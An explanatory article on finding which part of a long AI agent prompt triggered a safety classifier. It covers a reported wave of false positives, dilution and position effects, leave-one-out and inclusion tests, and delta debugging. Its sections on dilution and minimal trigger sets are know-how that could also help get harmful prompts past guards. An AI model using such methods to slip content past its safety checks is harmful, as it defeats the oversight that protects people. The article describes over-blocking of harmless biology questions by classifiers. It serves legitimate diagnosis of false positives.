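# Finding which part of a long agent prompt triggered a safety classifier

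## How an agent prompt is assembled, screened and blocked

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools to do things like open files, run commands and search the web. At each step, software assembles the text the model receives, called the composite prompt, from several sources. The user writes only a small part of it. Many providers run a safety classifier over the composite prompt. The classifier is a second, usually smaller model that scores the prompt for policy violations and blocks it when the score passes a threshold. The block applies to the whole prompt. Working out which part triggered it is an attribution problem, and most methods for solving it come from older research on explaining what machine-learning models do.

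In June 2026, Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the newly released model Claude Fable 5. He reported in issue 66657 of Claude Code's public tracker that the input classifier fired on the first turn of "essentially every session on my account", including one in which he typed only "hello!" (quoted in Claburn, 2026, *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, The Register). The classifier fired before the agent had opened a file or called a tool, and each time Claude Code switched to an older model, Opus 4.8.

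Since "hello!" could hardly be the cause, Famulare looked at what else Claude Code was sending. According to Hyrax's *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells code-review software, he concluded that the classifier was scoring the fixed preamble sent with every request: the system prompt, the tool definitions and the names of the tool servers he had connected. One of those servers was named IHME_Global_Burden_of_Disease_Historic_Projections, which a classifier for dangerous biology would treat as epidemic vocabulary.

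Famulare inferred this without access to the classifier's score or what had raised it. He could see only what he typed and that the classifier fired. Some other evidence supports him. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and content from connected services, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. The preamble that all Claude Code users share was probably not enough on its own, or nearly everyone's sessions would have failed, whereas Anthropic put the average at under five percent. This is consistent with an anonymous, undated test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, in which the classifier blocked none of 45 exam questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics sent to Fable 5 through Claude Code. Whatever triggered the classifier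 was probably specific to Famulare's account.

Something other than the epidemiology servers could still have triggered the block. According to claudefa.st, an unsigned user guide, the first request of a Claude Code session also includes the project's instruction file and the status of its code repository. Famulare reported that no repository content was in context, but an instruction file is easy to forget. One could test the servers' role by disconnecting them, typing "hello!" again and seeing whether the block goes away, but Hyrax's summary contains no record of such a test.

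### What goes into the prompt

At each turn, the agent's software resends the system prompt, tool definitions and all earlier messages. It also resends the model's past reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks", as Anthropic describes in a help article. A phrase that triggers the classifier once will therefore tend to trigger it on every later turn until someone removes it.

| Part | Who writes it | Who can read it, besides the provider |
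|---|---|---|
| System prompt (standing instructions) | The developer of the agent | The developer; often not the user |
| Tool names and descriptions | The developer for built-in tools, outside parties for tools the user connects | The developer; users mostly see just the names |
| Project instructions and skills (reusable instruction files) | The user, a colleague, or whoever published the skill | Anyone who can open the files |
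| Memory from earlier sessions | The model or the user | The developer and, in many products, the user |
| Retrieved files, web pages, tool results | Anyone at all | The developer; the user only on going to look |
| User messages | The user | The user and the developer |
| The model's earlier replies | The model | The user and the developer |
| The model's earlier reasoning | The model | Nobody in full: the developer holds an encrypted copy |

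The provenance of a piece of text is the source it came from, and it determines who can do something about a block. Famulare could disconnect a server but could not rewrite Claude Code's system prompt, and nobody who runs a search agent can rewrite the web pages it retrieves. A user looking for the cause of a block will also suspect the parts of the prompt they can read, and Famulare could see the server names in his settings.

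A segment is a unit of the composite prompt that an attribution method keeps or removes as a whole, such as a tool description, a file, a message or a single sentence. A span is any continuous stretch of text, from one word to many pages, that someone names as a cause of the classifier's decision. Segments and spans can differ in size. For example, a method that treats each tool description as one segment can trace the decision to a calendar tool's description, but not to a particular word in it.

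### Scores, thresholds and four kinds of classifier

A classifier turns a prompt *x* into a score *s(x)*, typically a number between 0 and 1. The provider picks a threshold *t* and blocks the prompt when *s(x)* ≥ *t*. A harmless prompt that is blocked is a false positive, and a harmful one that is not blocked is a false negative. Lowering *t* produces more false positives and fewer false negatives.

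Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives some idea of the trade-off between blocking ordinary actions and missing overreaching ones, though it concerns a related system that screens an agent's actions instead of its prompts. A fast first filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions in a sample of 10,000. Adding a slower second check of the actions the first had flagged reduced this to 0.4%, but raised the share of real overreaching actions that were missed from 6.6% to 17%, on a test set of only 52.

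Anthropic's "under five percent" for Fable 5 is the share of sessions in which the classifiers fired at all, rightly or wrongly, so it is neither of these rates. Claburn asked the company to quantify the refusals and got no immediate reply.

Safety classifiers come in roughly four kinds, and the kind matters later, because it determines what there is to attribute.

The type of classifier that takes the least compute is a small encoder, such as Meta's Prompt Guard, a network that processes a text in one pass and outputs a score for each label. Such models usually accept only short inputs, so the provider has to split a long prompt into windows and score them separately, which helps narrow down which part triggered the classifier.

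A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to answer with a verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe", and often the name of a policy category. Meta's Llama Guard works this way. The probability the model gives to the word "unsafe" serves as the score.

A probe is a small function that takes the main model's internal activations as input instead of text. These activations are long lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes a prompt. The probe is fitted to them and is often just a weighted sum mapped to a value between 0 and 1. Running it takes very little extra computation because the main model has already computed the activations. Its score depends on how the main model represents the whole context, so the same word can raise the score in one prompt and have no effect in another.

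Finally, a general model can act as a judge. It receives the policy as written instructions, along with the material to assess, and replies with a decision. Auto mode uses Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 as its judge. A judge can also write out its reasons, but these are also generated text and may not match what drove the decision.

It is hard to tell from Anthropic's announcements which kind of classifier guards Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the classifiers as "smaller, automated AI systems" trained on data that Anthropic built from written rules about allowed and restricted content. That description would fit at least two of the four kinds.

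### A block is different from a refusal by the model

The main model can also refuse a request itself. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists that training as a separate safeguard from the classifiers. A refusal by the model is easy to confuse with a block by a classifier because, according to Bricken, Murag and Grace's *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (2026), both reach the developer labelled "refusal". Any accompanying category, they add, identifies which classifier fired.

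The search for a trigger should start by establishing whether a classifier blocked the exchange or the model itself refused. The model that writes the answers also produces the refusals, and they can vary between runs because it picks its words with some randomness. If the model refused, deleting segments of the prompt will help explain the model's behavior, not the classifier's. Classifiers can also react to what the model is writing. If the block arrives halfway through a reply, the cause may lie in the reply, and removing parts of the prompt won't show it directly.

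Resending the same prompt after a classifier block seldom helps. Bricken and colleagues warn developers that the blocked content is still in the conversation history, so the same model will decline again.

### What an outsider can see

How much of this anyone can investigate depends on access, and there are three levels.

A researcher who has the classifier's weights, the numbers that define it, can use every method. They can compute gradients, which measure how much the score would change if each word's numerical representation changed slightly, or trace each word's contribution through the network's layers. Developers who run an open-weight guard on their own machines have this access.

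An investigator who can see the classifier's scores but not its weights cannot compute gradients, and has to alter the prompt, send it again and record the new score. Removing one segment at a time works with this level of access. Shapley values and surrogates also work. A Shapley value averages a segment's contribution over all the orders in which the segments could be added. A surrogate is a simple model fitted to the classifier's behaviour on altered copies of one prompt.

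With verdict-only access, the developer learns only whether the classifier blocked the prompt. They can still search for a small set of segments that is blocked on its own, or for a set whose removal lifts the block, but they can't see changes in the score that leave the verdict the same. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and removing a tool description lowers a prompt's score from 0.92 to 0.61. With access to the scores, the developer could tell that the description was the main cause of the block, or at least a large one. With only the verdicts, they see that both versions were blocked and have no reason to think the description mattered.

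Most people who build on commercial models are at this third level, or barely above it. *Refusals and fallback*, part of Anthropic's current developer documentation, states that a blocked request may return a policy category and a short explanation, but lists no field for a score or a location. For one category, requests that the model reproduce its private reasoning, Anthropic advises developers to check their system prompts, skills and tool descriptions for the wording at fault. This suggests where the wording may have come from, but developers have to find it themselves.

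Mike Loukides wrote in O'Reilly Radar that he had used a skill daily for a couple of months to check his own reading when the safeguards of another Anthropic model, Sonnet 5, suddenly flagged it. The error message mentioned cybersecurity. Anthropic may have retuned the classifier, or the skill may have added something new to the prompt that day, but Loukides couldn't tell from the message.

Someone without access to the provider's classifier can instead run an open-weight guard on the same prompt and study its scores and gradients. These describe only the open guard, and the provider's classifier may respond to different words.

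### Attribution, faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution assigns responsibility for one decision to parts of the input. It may be a number for every segment or just a highlighted span. It can be good in two different ways: faithfulness is how well it reflects what the classifier relied on, and plausibility is how well it matches what people, or another model, would point to.

Famulare's explanation is very plausible, since it is easy to see why a biology classifier might react to a server named after the global burden of disease. But it may not be faithful to what the classifier actually reacted to. If the trigger was an ordinary sentence in an instruction file, the explanation would be just as plausible but wrong. Plausibility is also much easier to check, because a person can judge it by reading the explanation, while checking faithfulness takes an experiment on the classifier.

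### A block without a harmful span

A blocked prompt often contains no harmful sentence. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic explains that it deliberately set the cybersecurity classifiers to fire on some requests it knew were likely benign. It calls this a safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so fewer dangerous requests pass by looking almost safe. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It was stricter still in biology, and later wrote that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

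Even the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. In the anonymous test, the classifier blocked 43 of 120 multiple-choice questions, including all 15 on high-school biology, one of which was about natural selection in giraffes. It blocked only 11 of the 15 on virology and none of the 15 on computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions through the same set-up. The samples are small and the tester is unknown, but the results agree with what Anthropic has said about its settings.

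An attribution method identifies the words that moved a prompt's classifier score, whether or not they are harmful. In the harmless prompt "What is protein?", for example, that word is presumably "protein". The span the method returns is the part that pushed the prompt over the provider's threshold, which may be low enough to flag clearly harmless prompts. A developer who treats the highlighted words as a violation, or a manager who treats them as evidence against the colleague who wrote them, will therefore misread the result.

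The boundary between flagged and allowed prompts also changes over time. "What is protein?" got a normal answer within days. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the biology classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology-related switches in its own tests. An attribution made in June applied to the June classifier, so a developer who renamed a tool because of it may no longer have needed the new name by the end of the summer.

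## Removing one part of the prompt at a time

The most direct way to find out what triggered a safety classifier is to remove one part of the prompt, score what is left and see how far the score falls. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed that 26 published explanation methods, some much more elaborate, are variations on this idea. The methods differ in how they remove a part, which model output they measure, and how they turn the measurements into a result for each part. Covert and colleagues trace the reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference: if an outcome occurs in only one of two cases, and the cases differ in a single circumstance, that circumstance is the cause or part of the cause.

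It is hard to remove one part of a prompt while keeping everything else the same. Removing text also shortens the prompt and shifts the position of whatever follows, and it can leave a prompt that no agent would ever send.

### Choosing the segments

The investigator first has to decide what counts as one part. They can divide the prompt by source, so that each tool description, file or message is one part. They can also divide it into sentences, fixed-length windows, or single tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a model reads.

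Small segments locate the trigger more precisely, but removing one often changes little, because the neighbouring text carries the same information. If someone deletes the word "influenza" from a report on influenza, the classifier can still react to "flu", "strain" and "vaccine". Single tokens work better when the prompt is short. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) masked one token at a time in harmless prompts of about a sentence, such as a question about how to "strangle" a tangled mess of Christmas lights, to find the words that made the model Llama-3.1-8B refuse. Masking identified the annotated trigger words with an accuracy of 0.71, compared with 0.76 for a gradient method and 0.82 for an approximation of Shapley values. The annotations mark words that *might* cause a refusal, so a match doesn't show that the word did cause one. The figures also concern refusals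 by the model itself, not decisions by a separate classifier.

Splitting the prompt into fixed-length windows suits someone who has only the raw text and doesn't know how the software assembled it. But the boundaries are arbitrary and may cut a sentence or trigger phrase in half. Splitting by sentence gives parts that are easier to read, but much of an agent's prompt is code, file listings and structured data, which have no sentences.

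For a developer, splitting the prompt by provenance is usually the best place to start. The agent's software assembled the segments, so their boundaries are already known. The test also identifies something the developer can often change, such as a tool's name. If the segment responsible is a forty-page document, the developer can then divide it into sentences or windows and repeat the test on those.

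There is some evidence that classifiers treat text from different sources differently. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) examined detectors of prompt injection, which is text planted in a web page or file to hijack an agent. It reports that one detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of harmless web pages and 1.2% of harmless emails, but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs in one agent benchmark and 66.9% in another. The flagged outputs contained no instructions, and a typical one was a password confirmation. Other detectors flagged almost none of the same outputs. A developer who knows their detector has this weakness can test the tool outputs first, but only if they have divided the prompt by the source of the text.

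It is safer to treat a tool call and its result as one segment and remove them together. The prompt records the call and then the result, and the two usually share an identifier. If an investigator removes only the call, many providers' interfaces reject the request as malformed, and the investigator gets no verdict. A guard model on the investigator's own machine will still return a score, but for a conversation that contains a result without its call. Deleting a tool's description causes a milder version of this problem, because the prompt may still contain calls to a tool it no longer describes.

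### What stands in for the missing text

The investigator also has to choose whether to delete the part or replace it. Deleting it shortens the prompt. Replacing it with neutral text of equal length, such as a passage from an encyclopedia, keeps the prompt the same length. Another option is a mask token, a special symbol that marks a missing word in the training of some models.

Any of these can produce text unlike anything in the classifier's training data, and the classifier's score for such out-of-distribution input can be close to arbitrary. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives a simple example. Suppose someone trains a classifier to label single words as positive or negative, then explains its decisions by replacing each word with the mask token. Every explanation compares the word's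 score with the mask token's score. The mask token never appeared in the training data, so its score depends largely on accidents such as the network's random starting weights. Two classifiers trained on the same words could therefore assign very different importance to "excellent".

Hase and colleagues accept that, for a given trained classifier, the replacement caused the change in score. They object that people take an importance score to reflect what the classifier learned from its data, when part of the score comes from the random initialization and other choices the designer made.

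Deleting a block can lower the classifier's score for a strange reason. This matters little to a developer who is thinking of deleting a tool description, because they need the score of the prompt they would send next, whatever the reason for it. A developer who wants to know what the classifier has learned about epidemiology needs to worry much more about the reason. For repairing a prompt, deletion has an advantage over other replacements, such as mask tokens, because it tests a prompt the developer might actually send.

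To compare replacements, Hase and colleagues trained two small encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, on two standard sentence-classification tasks, with ten training runs each. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, tried five replacements for the same tokens, and measured how much accuracy fell. Accuracy fell relatively little with the mask token or with an attention mask, a setting inside the network that blocks input from the removed tokens. Deleting the tokens lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 percentage points more than the attention mask did for RoBERTa on film reviews. Setting the tokens' numerical representations to zero lowered it by up to 10.5 points more than the mask token did for BERT on the same task.

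What helped more than any choice of replacement was training the classifier on added copies of its examples with most tokens removed, so that such text was no longer new to it. This raised accuracy on altered inputs by up to 22.9 points and almost erased the differences between replacements, while accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by 0.7 points on average. Only whoever trains the classifier can do this. Using the attention mask also requires running the model yourself, and guard models built on text-generating language models generally have no mask token. A developer outside the company can therefore only delete part of the prompt or replace it with neutral text.

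Neutral text also affects the verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of Llama Guard and two general models instructed to act as guards. Adding five harmless Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful queries changed 10.9% of verdicts on average, ranging from 3% to 24% across the guards. On 1,569 harmless queries that look risky, about 14% of verdicts changed. In both sets, most changes were from "unsafe" to "safe". Adding just one passage produced most of the effect.

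If an investigator replaces a harmless segment with a Wikipedia passage, the score may therefore fall because of the passage, and the investigator may wrongly blame the segment. Random passages changed fewer verdicts than relevant ones for three of the guards but more for the other two, so choosing passages by relevance won't reliably solve this. The investigator can repeat the test with several fillers. They can also put the same filler in place of a segment that almost certainly plays no part, such as a list of time zones, and see how far the score moves.

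### Share and position

Removing a segment increases the proportion of the prompt that each remaining segment takes up. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, measured how much this matters by placing short harmful passages in harmless Wikipedia text and testing 15 guard models. As the prompts grew from about 250 words to about 32,000, the share of harmful prompts that the guards caught fell from 76% to 25%. When the researchers instead filled the same lengths with copies of the harmful passage, so that nothing diluted it, the share caught fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution, and a smaller part came from length itself.

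Guards also caught harmful prompts more often when the passage was at the very beginning or end than when it was in between, and the gap grew from about 7 points at 250 words to 31 points at 16,000. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, found a somewhat different pattern when they gave general models numbered lists of sentences and had them pick out the harmful ones. In prompts of 1,500 tokens, Llama 3 found the most when the harmful sentences were at the beginning and the fewest when they were at the end. Picking out sentences is a different task from judging a whole prompt, and the models were different too, so it's not surprising that the results disagree about the end of the prompt. Because of this disagreement, an investigator can't apply one standard correction for position.

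These experiments used text that a guard should catch. Dilution probably also works on harmless text that a guard flags by mistake, since guards flagged the harmless queries tested by She and colleagues less often when Wikipedia passages surrounded them. Passages after the first made little further difference in their experiment, but Chen and colleagues saw detection keep falling as they added text.

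Dilution can give a segment a negative score. Suppose a prompt contains a 10,000-word server log and a short tool description that raises the classifier's score. If the investigator deletes the log, the tool description makes up a much larger share of what remains, and the score may rise. If it does, the log was keeping the score down in this prompt, but not because of its subject. A log on any other harmless subject might have had the same effect.

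### Leave-one-out, inclusion and sliding windows

Let *N* be the set of all segments in the prompt and *S* any selection of them. The value function *v(S)* is the classifier's score when only the segments in *S* are present and the chosen replacement stands in for the rest. *v(N)* is the score of the full prompt, and *v(∅)* is the score with every segment removed. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) calls these "subset functions". They can represent many different ways of removing text, so an investigator can switch from deleting segments to replacing them with neutral text without changing the rest of the method.

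Leave-one-out scores segment *i* by how far the score falls when that segment alone is missing:

*v(N) − v(N without i)*

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied this to text early on. They erased one word at a time from film reviews and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood that a classifier gave to the correct label. Some words had negative importance, meaning the classifier did better without them. One was "lacks", in a favourable review of a film that made up in intelligence for what it lacked in originality. Similarly, the most useful finding in a wrongly blocked prompt may be a segment that lowers the score, which the developer should keep.

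The inclusion test works from the other end. It scores segment *i* by how far the score rises when that segment alone is present:

*v({i}) − v(∅)*

Covert and colleagues list an older, related test in which a researcher trains a separate model on each feature alone and sees how well each model predicts.

*v(∅)* is the score of an empty prompt, an input that hardly ever occurs, so the out-of-distribution problem is at its worst here. Experiments by Chen and colleagues show why this baseline needs to be subtracted. They took long prompts that each contained a harmful passage and used an attention mask to hide everything else. The share that six guards caught rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When the researchers instead left only an equal amount of harmless filler visible, the guards still flagged 24.0%, even though the researchers had already discarded every piece of filler that any of several guards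 flagged. The masking itself probably caused part of this. If a guard flags a segment on its own, an investigator who doesn't check the baseline might wrongly blame the segment.

The rise from 47.8% to 70.2% also calls for caution, because a segment can look more suspicious alone than in the full prompt, where other text dilutes it. A developer can reduce both problems by keeping a small realistic base in every test, such as the system prompt and a one-line request, and treating that base as the empty set.

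For text with no natural segments, the investigator can slide a window along the prompt, remove whatever it covers and record how far the classifier's score drops at each position. This method, called occlusion, comes from image recognition, where Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus introduced it in 2014 by moving a grey square across photographs. In a prompt of 20,000 tokens, a window of 200 tokens that moves 100 at a time produces 199 altered prompts. Nearly every token falls inside two windows, and the investigator assigns it the average of the two drops. The overlap helps when a trigger phrase lies across the edge of one window, since the next window will usually cover all of it. Occlusion is still leave-one-out with a different way of choosing segments, so it can also miss the triggers when a prompt contains two separate ones.

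Scores between 0 and 1 can also hide an effect, because they bunch together near the ends. If removing a file lowers the score from 0.999 to 0.99, the drop looks negligible, but the odds of "unsafe" have fallen from about 1,000:1 to about 100:1. For this reason, investigators who can see the model's raw outputs often use the logarithm of the odds, as Chen and colleagues did when they measured how dilution lowers a guard's odds of answering "unsafe".

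### When two segments share the responsibility

Suppose a county health department uses an agent to write a newsletter about flu vaccination, and a classifier wrongly blocks its prompt. The prompt has four segments: a system prompt, a set of tool descriptions *T* that includes one for a disease-surveillance database, a retrieved file *R* about last winter's flu strains, and a user message requesting a 200-word summary. The classifier blocks any prompt that scores 0.5 or more, and the full prompt scores 0.9. Only *T* and *R* affect the score.

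*T* and *R* could have produced that score in two simple ways. In case 1, either one is enough to trigger the block. In case 2, the block requires both. The scores below are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

| | Case 1: either suffices | Case 2: both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither present, *v(∅)* | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Only *T* present | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Only *R* present | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Both present | 0.9 | 0.9 |
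| Leave-one-out score of *T*, and of *R* | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Inclusion score of *T*, and of *R* | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 |

In case 1, leave-one-out gives *T* and *R* just 0.1 each, although together they raised the score from 0.1 to 0.9. When the investigator removes *T*, the file *R* keeps the score high, and vice versa. A developer who looked only at these numbers could conclude that neither segment matters much and look for a cause elsewhere. The inclusion test has the opposite weakness. It finds both causes in case 1 but neither in case 2, where each is harmless without the other.

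The leave-one-out scores don't add up to the total either. The two segments together raise the classifier's score by 0.8, but their leave-one-out scores sum to 0.2 in case 1 and 1.6 in case 2. Shapley values do add up, but they give *T* and *R* 0.4 each in both cases, so they can't distinguish the two. Leave-one-out and inclusion can do so when run together. A low leave-one-out score with a high inclusion score suggests that another segment can also trigger the classifier on its own, while the reverse suggests that the segment triggers it only in combination with another. The difference matters to the developer because lifting the block requires changing both segments in case 1 but only one of them in case 2.

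Case 1 is probably common in agent prompts because they contain so much repetition. When an agent reads a file and quotes from it in a reply, the software resends both at every later turn. In many agents, each tool's name includes its server's name, so a server with ten tools puts the same words into the prompt ten times. If Famulare's epidemiology servers set off the classifier, removing a single tool description might have changed almost nothing. The investigator can address this by grouping the copies into one segment and removing the whole server at once. But this only works for duplicates the investigator can recognise, and a tool description and a file that set off the classifier for similar reasons may have no words in common.

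Causes can also build on each other without exactly fitting either case. NotInject is a collection of harmless prompts that contain words typical of prompt injections. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that one guard, Granite, flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. If each word had an independent 1.77% chance of triggering Granite, three words would trigger it about 5% of the time, so the words seem to reinforce each other. This is weak evidence, because the percentages correspond to only about 2 and 12 prompts out of 113 in each group, and the groups differ in other ways. Another guard, Qwen3Guard, flagged none of the prompts with one trigger word and 4 of those with three.

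### What is lost without the score

In case 1, a developer who sees only the classifier's verdict could remove each of the four segments in turn and be blocked all four times, since the score never falls below 0.8. These verdicts would give the developer no reason to suspect *T* or *R* in particular.

The inclusion test still works in case 1, because the classifier blocks *T* alone and *R* alone and lets the other two segments through. Leave-one-out works in case 2, because removing either *T* or *R* lifts the block. A developer with verdict-only access should therefore run both tests before concluding that no single segment is responsible. Both tests can fail in a prompt with more segments. If the classifier reacts to at least two of three related files appearing together, it will still block the prompt after the developer removes one of them, and it will let each file through alone.

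The verdicts also depend on the provider's threshold. If it were 0.85 instead of 0.5, the full prompt in case 1 would still be blocked with a score of 0.9, but *T* alone and *R* alone would pass with scores of 0.8, as would the prompt with either one removed. The developer would see the same verdicts as in case 2. The classifier's scores would be unchanged, but *T* and *R* would trigger the block only when both were present, although either was enough at 0.5.

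### Using both tests to repair a prompt

*Optimizing a Margin of Safety via Prompt Repair for Large Language Models*, by Tang, Pitis and McIlraith, combines the two tests in a procedure for editing prompts. The procedure was designed to make a model behave more safely and scores the model's own preferences, but it can also be used with a classifier's output.

Each of the five scenarios has two prewritten replies, one that follows the policy and one that breaks it. In the privacy scenario, a user asks for the last four digits of a client's social security number. One reply declines and the other gives four digits. The margin of safety *M(x)* of a prompt *x* is the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to the reply that follows the policy, minus the same average for the reply that breaks it. A positive margin means that the reply that follows the policy has the higher average.

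Tang and colleagues treated each sentence in the instructions as a segment. For leave-one-out, they removed one sentence from the full prompt and measured how much the margin rose, so a positive result meant that the sentence had made the prompt riskier. For inclusion, which they call "add-one-in", they added one sentence to a minimal prompt that contained only the task, which avoids the trouble with scoring an empty prompt. The procedure then deleted any sentence whose removal raised the margin by more than 0.2 and added any candidate sentence that raised it by more than 0.15. It kept the edited prompt only if the margin rose by at least 0.1 overall. They set these thresholds by inspection and ran everything on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model.

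In the privacy scenario, a sentence conveying urgency was the largest source of risk under leave-one-out, followed by sentences that demanded evidence or appealed to authority. A sentence about protecting personal information did the most to keep the model safe. The margin rose by 14.41 after the researchers deleted the urgent sentence, added a statement of the policy and reinforced the protective sentences. If that figure is an average per token, as their definition implies, the odds in favour of the safe reply rose by a factor of about 1.8 million for each token. Such a large change from editing a few sentences is hard to believe, so the figure may be a total over the whole reply.

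The two tests agreed about most sentences in this scenario. One exception was a sentence labelled "conflicts", which slightly raised the margin in the full prompt but lowered it when added alone. Tang and colleagues suggest that it counteracted the pressure from the other sentences, which weren't there in the minimal prompt. Neither test alone would have revealed this kind of interaction. Their algorithm calculates an inclusion score for every existing sentence, but it uses only the leave-one-out scores to decide what to delete. Two sentences that each do the same damage could therefore both stay in the prompt, just as *T* and *R* would be missed in case 1.

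The researchers also tried five variations of the user's request in each scenario, such as a different name or a passport number in place of the social security digits. The average margin rose in all five scenarios, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. They reran the whole procedure for each variation, and it returns the original prompt whenever an edit doesn't help enough, so the margin could not have fallen. The experiment also doesn't show that an edit found with one request would help with another. Nor does it show that the model would write safer replies, because the researchers used the same kind of prepared replies to choose the edits and to grade them.

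A developer could use the same steps on a harmless prompt that a guard blocks by mistake, using the guard's score instead of the margin. They would run both tests, reword or remove the segments that stand out, and score the edited prompt. To avoid the weakness in this experiment, they should then test the edited tool description or file, without changing it further, with other ordinary requests the agent receives.

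## Searching for the smallest part that triggers the block

When several segments contribute to a block, testing them one at a time can miss them all, so the investigator has to test sets of segments. A minimal sufficient set is one that the classifier blocks on its own but no longer blocks if any segment is dropped. A minimal removal set is one whose removal lifts the block, when removing only part of it would not. In the flu newsletter example, where *T* is the tool descriptions and *R* is the retrieved file, the minimal sufficient sets in one case are the minimal removal sets in the other.

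| | Case 1: either suffices | Case 2: both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient sets | {*T*} or {*R*} | {*T*, *R*} |
| Minimal removal sets | {*T*, *R*} | {*T*} or {*R*} |

This follows from the general rule that a removal set must include at least one segment from every sufficient set. Otherwise, one sufficient set would remain intact and the classifier would still block the prompt. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) used an older result about inconsistent logical formulas to derive the full version, which is that the minimal removal sets are exactly the minimal sets that include a segment from every sufficient set, and the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal sets that include a segment from every removal set. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives an example like case 2, in which features 2 and 3 are sufficient together and removing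 either one is enough. Someone who has found all the sufficient sets can therefore work out the removal sets without sending anything more to the classifier. The smallest removal set is hard to compute for large problems, though *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern solvers manage it in practice.

The rule depends on how these papers define sufficiency. A set of features is sufficient only if the decision holds whatever values the other features take. A developer testing prompts tries only one replacement for the missing text, and usually just leaves it out. The rule then holds only if adding text never lifts a block, but added text can dilute the triggering part enough to lift it.

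A developer who wants to fix a false positive needs the removal set. Rewriting only one sufficient set can leave another trigger in place, as in case 1, or change more than necessary, as in case 2. The sufficient set is more useful for reporting the mistake to the provider, because it is a short, harmless prompt that reproduces the block.

### Halving the prompt

Suppose the newsletter agent now has four tool descriptions and four files. Segments 1 to 4 describe a calendar, an email tool, the disease-surveillance database and a translation tool. Segments 5 to 8 are a style guide, the clinics' opening hours, the report on last winter's flu strains and a list of addresses. Every test keeps the system prompt and the user's request.

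If only segment 7, the flu report, triggers the classifier, the developer can find it by repeatedly halving the prompt. They send segments 1–4, which the classifier allows, and then 5–8, which it blocks. They discard the first half and split the second into 5–6, which the classifier allows, and 7–8, which it blocks. Then they send 7 alone, and the classifier blocks it. This takes five tests. Each doubling of the number of segments adds at most two more, so 1,024 segments would take no more than 20.

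Halving does worse when segments 3 and 7 are both involved. In case 1, where either is enough to trigger the block, the classifier blocks 1–4, then 3–4, then 3 alone. The search ends there, and the developer never tests the flu report. In case 2, where the block requires both, the classifier allows both 1–4 and 5–8, so halving can't narrow the search.

### Delta debugging

Software engineers had the same problem with inputs that crash programs. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, solved it with an algorithm called delta debugging, whose minimizing version is known as ddmin. It starts like halving but has something else to try when both halves pass:

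1. Cut the input into pieces, two at first, and test each piece alone. If one still triggers the failure, keep only that piece and start again.
2. If none does, test the input with each piece left out in turn. If the failure persists without some piece, discard that piece.
3. If every piece seems to be needed, cut the input into twice as many pieces and repeat. Stop when the pieces are single segments and none can go.

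In case 2, the search runs as follows.

| Test | Segments kept | Verdict | What the developer does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1–4; 5–8 | Both allowed | Cuts the prompt into quarters |
| 3–6 | 1–2; 3–4; 5–6; 7–8 | All allowed | Leaves out one quarter at a time |
| 7 | 3–8 | Blocked | Discards 1 and 2 |
| 8 | 3, 4, 7, 8 | Blocked | Discards 5 and 6, cuts into single segments |
| 9–12 | 3; 4; 7; 8 | All allowed | Leaves out one segment at a time |
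| 13 | 4, 7, 8 | Allowed | Keeps 3 |
| 14 | 3, 7, 8 | Blocked | Discards 4 |
| 15 | 3, 8 | Allowed | Keeps 7 |
| 16 | 3, 7 | Blocked | Discards 8 and stops |

The result is {3, 7}, the database description and the flu report. If adding text never lifts a block, half of the tests were unnecessary. For example, the classifier had allowed 1–4, so it would also allow 1–2. Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, a manuscript version of the same work, recommends skipping such tests, which would leave eight.

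The algorithm guarantees that dropping any single segment from the result lifts the block, but a smaller set that triggers the block may exist elsewhere in the prompt. To rule that out, the developer might have to test every possible selection of segments, which means 256 tests for eight segments and about a trillion for forty. In the worst case ddmin needs *n*² + 3*n* tests for *n* segments, or 88 for eight, but it usually needs far fewer. Zeller reduced an 896-line web page that crashed the Mozilla browser to one line in 57 tests.

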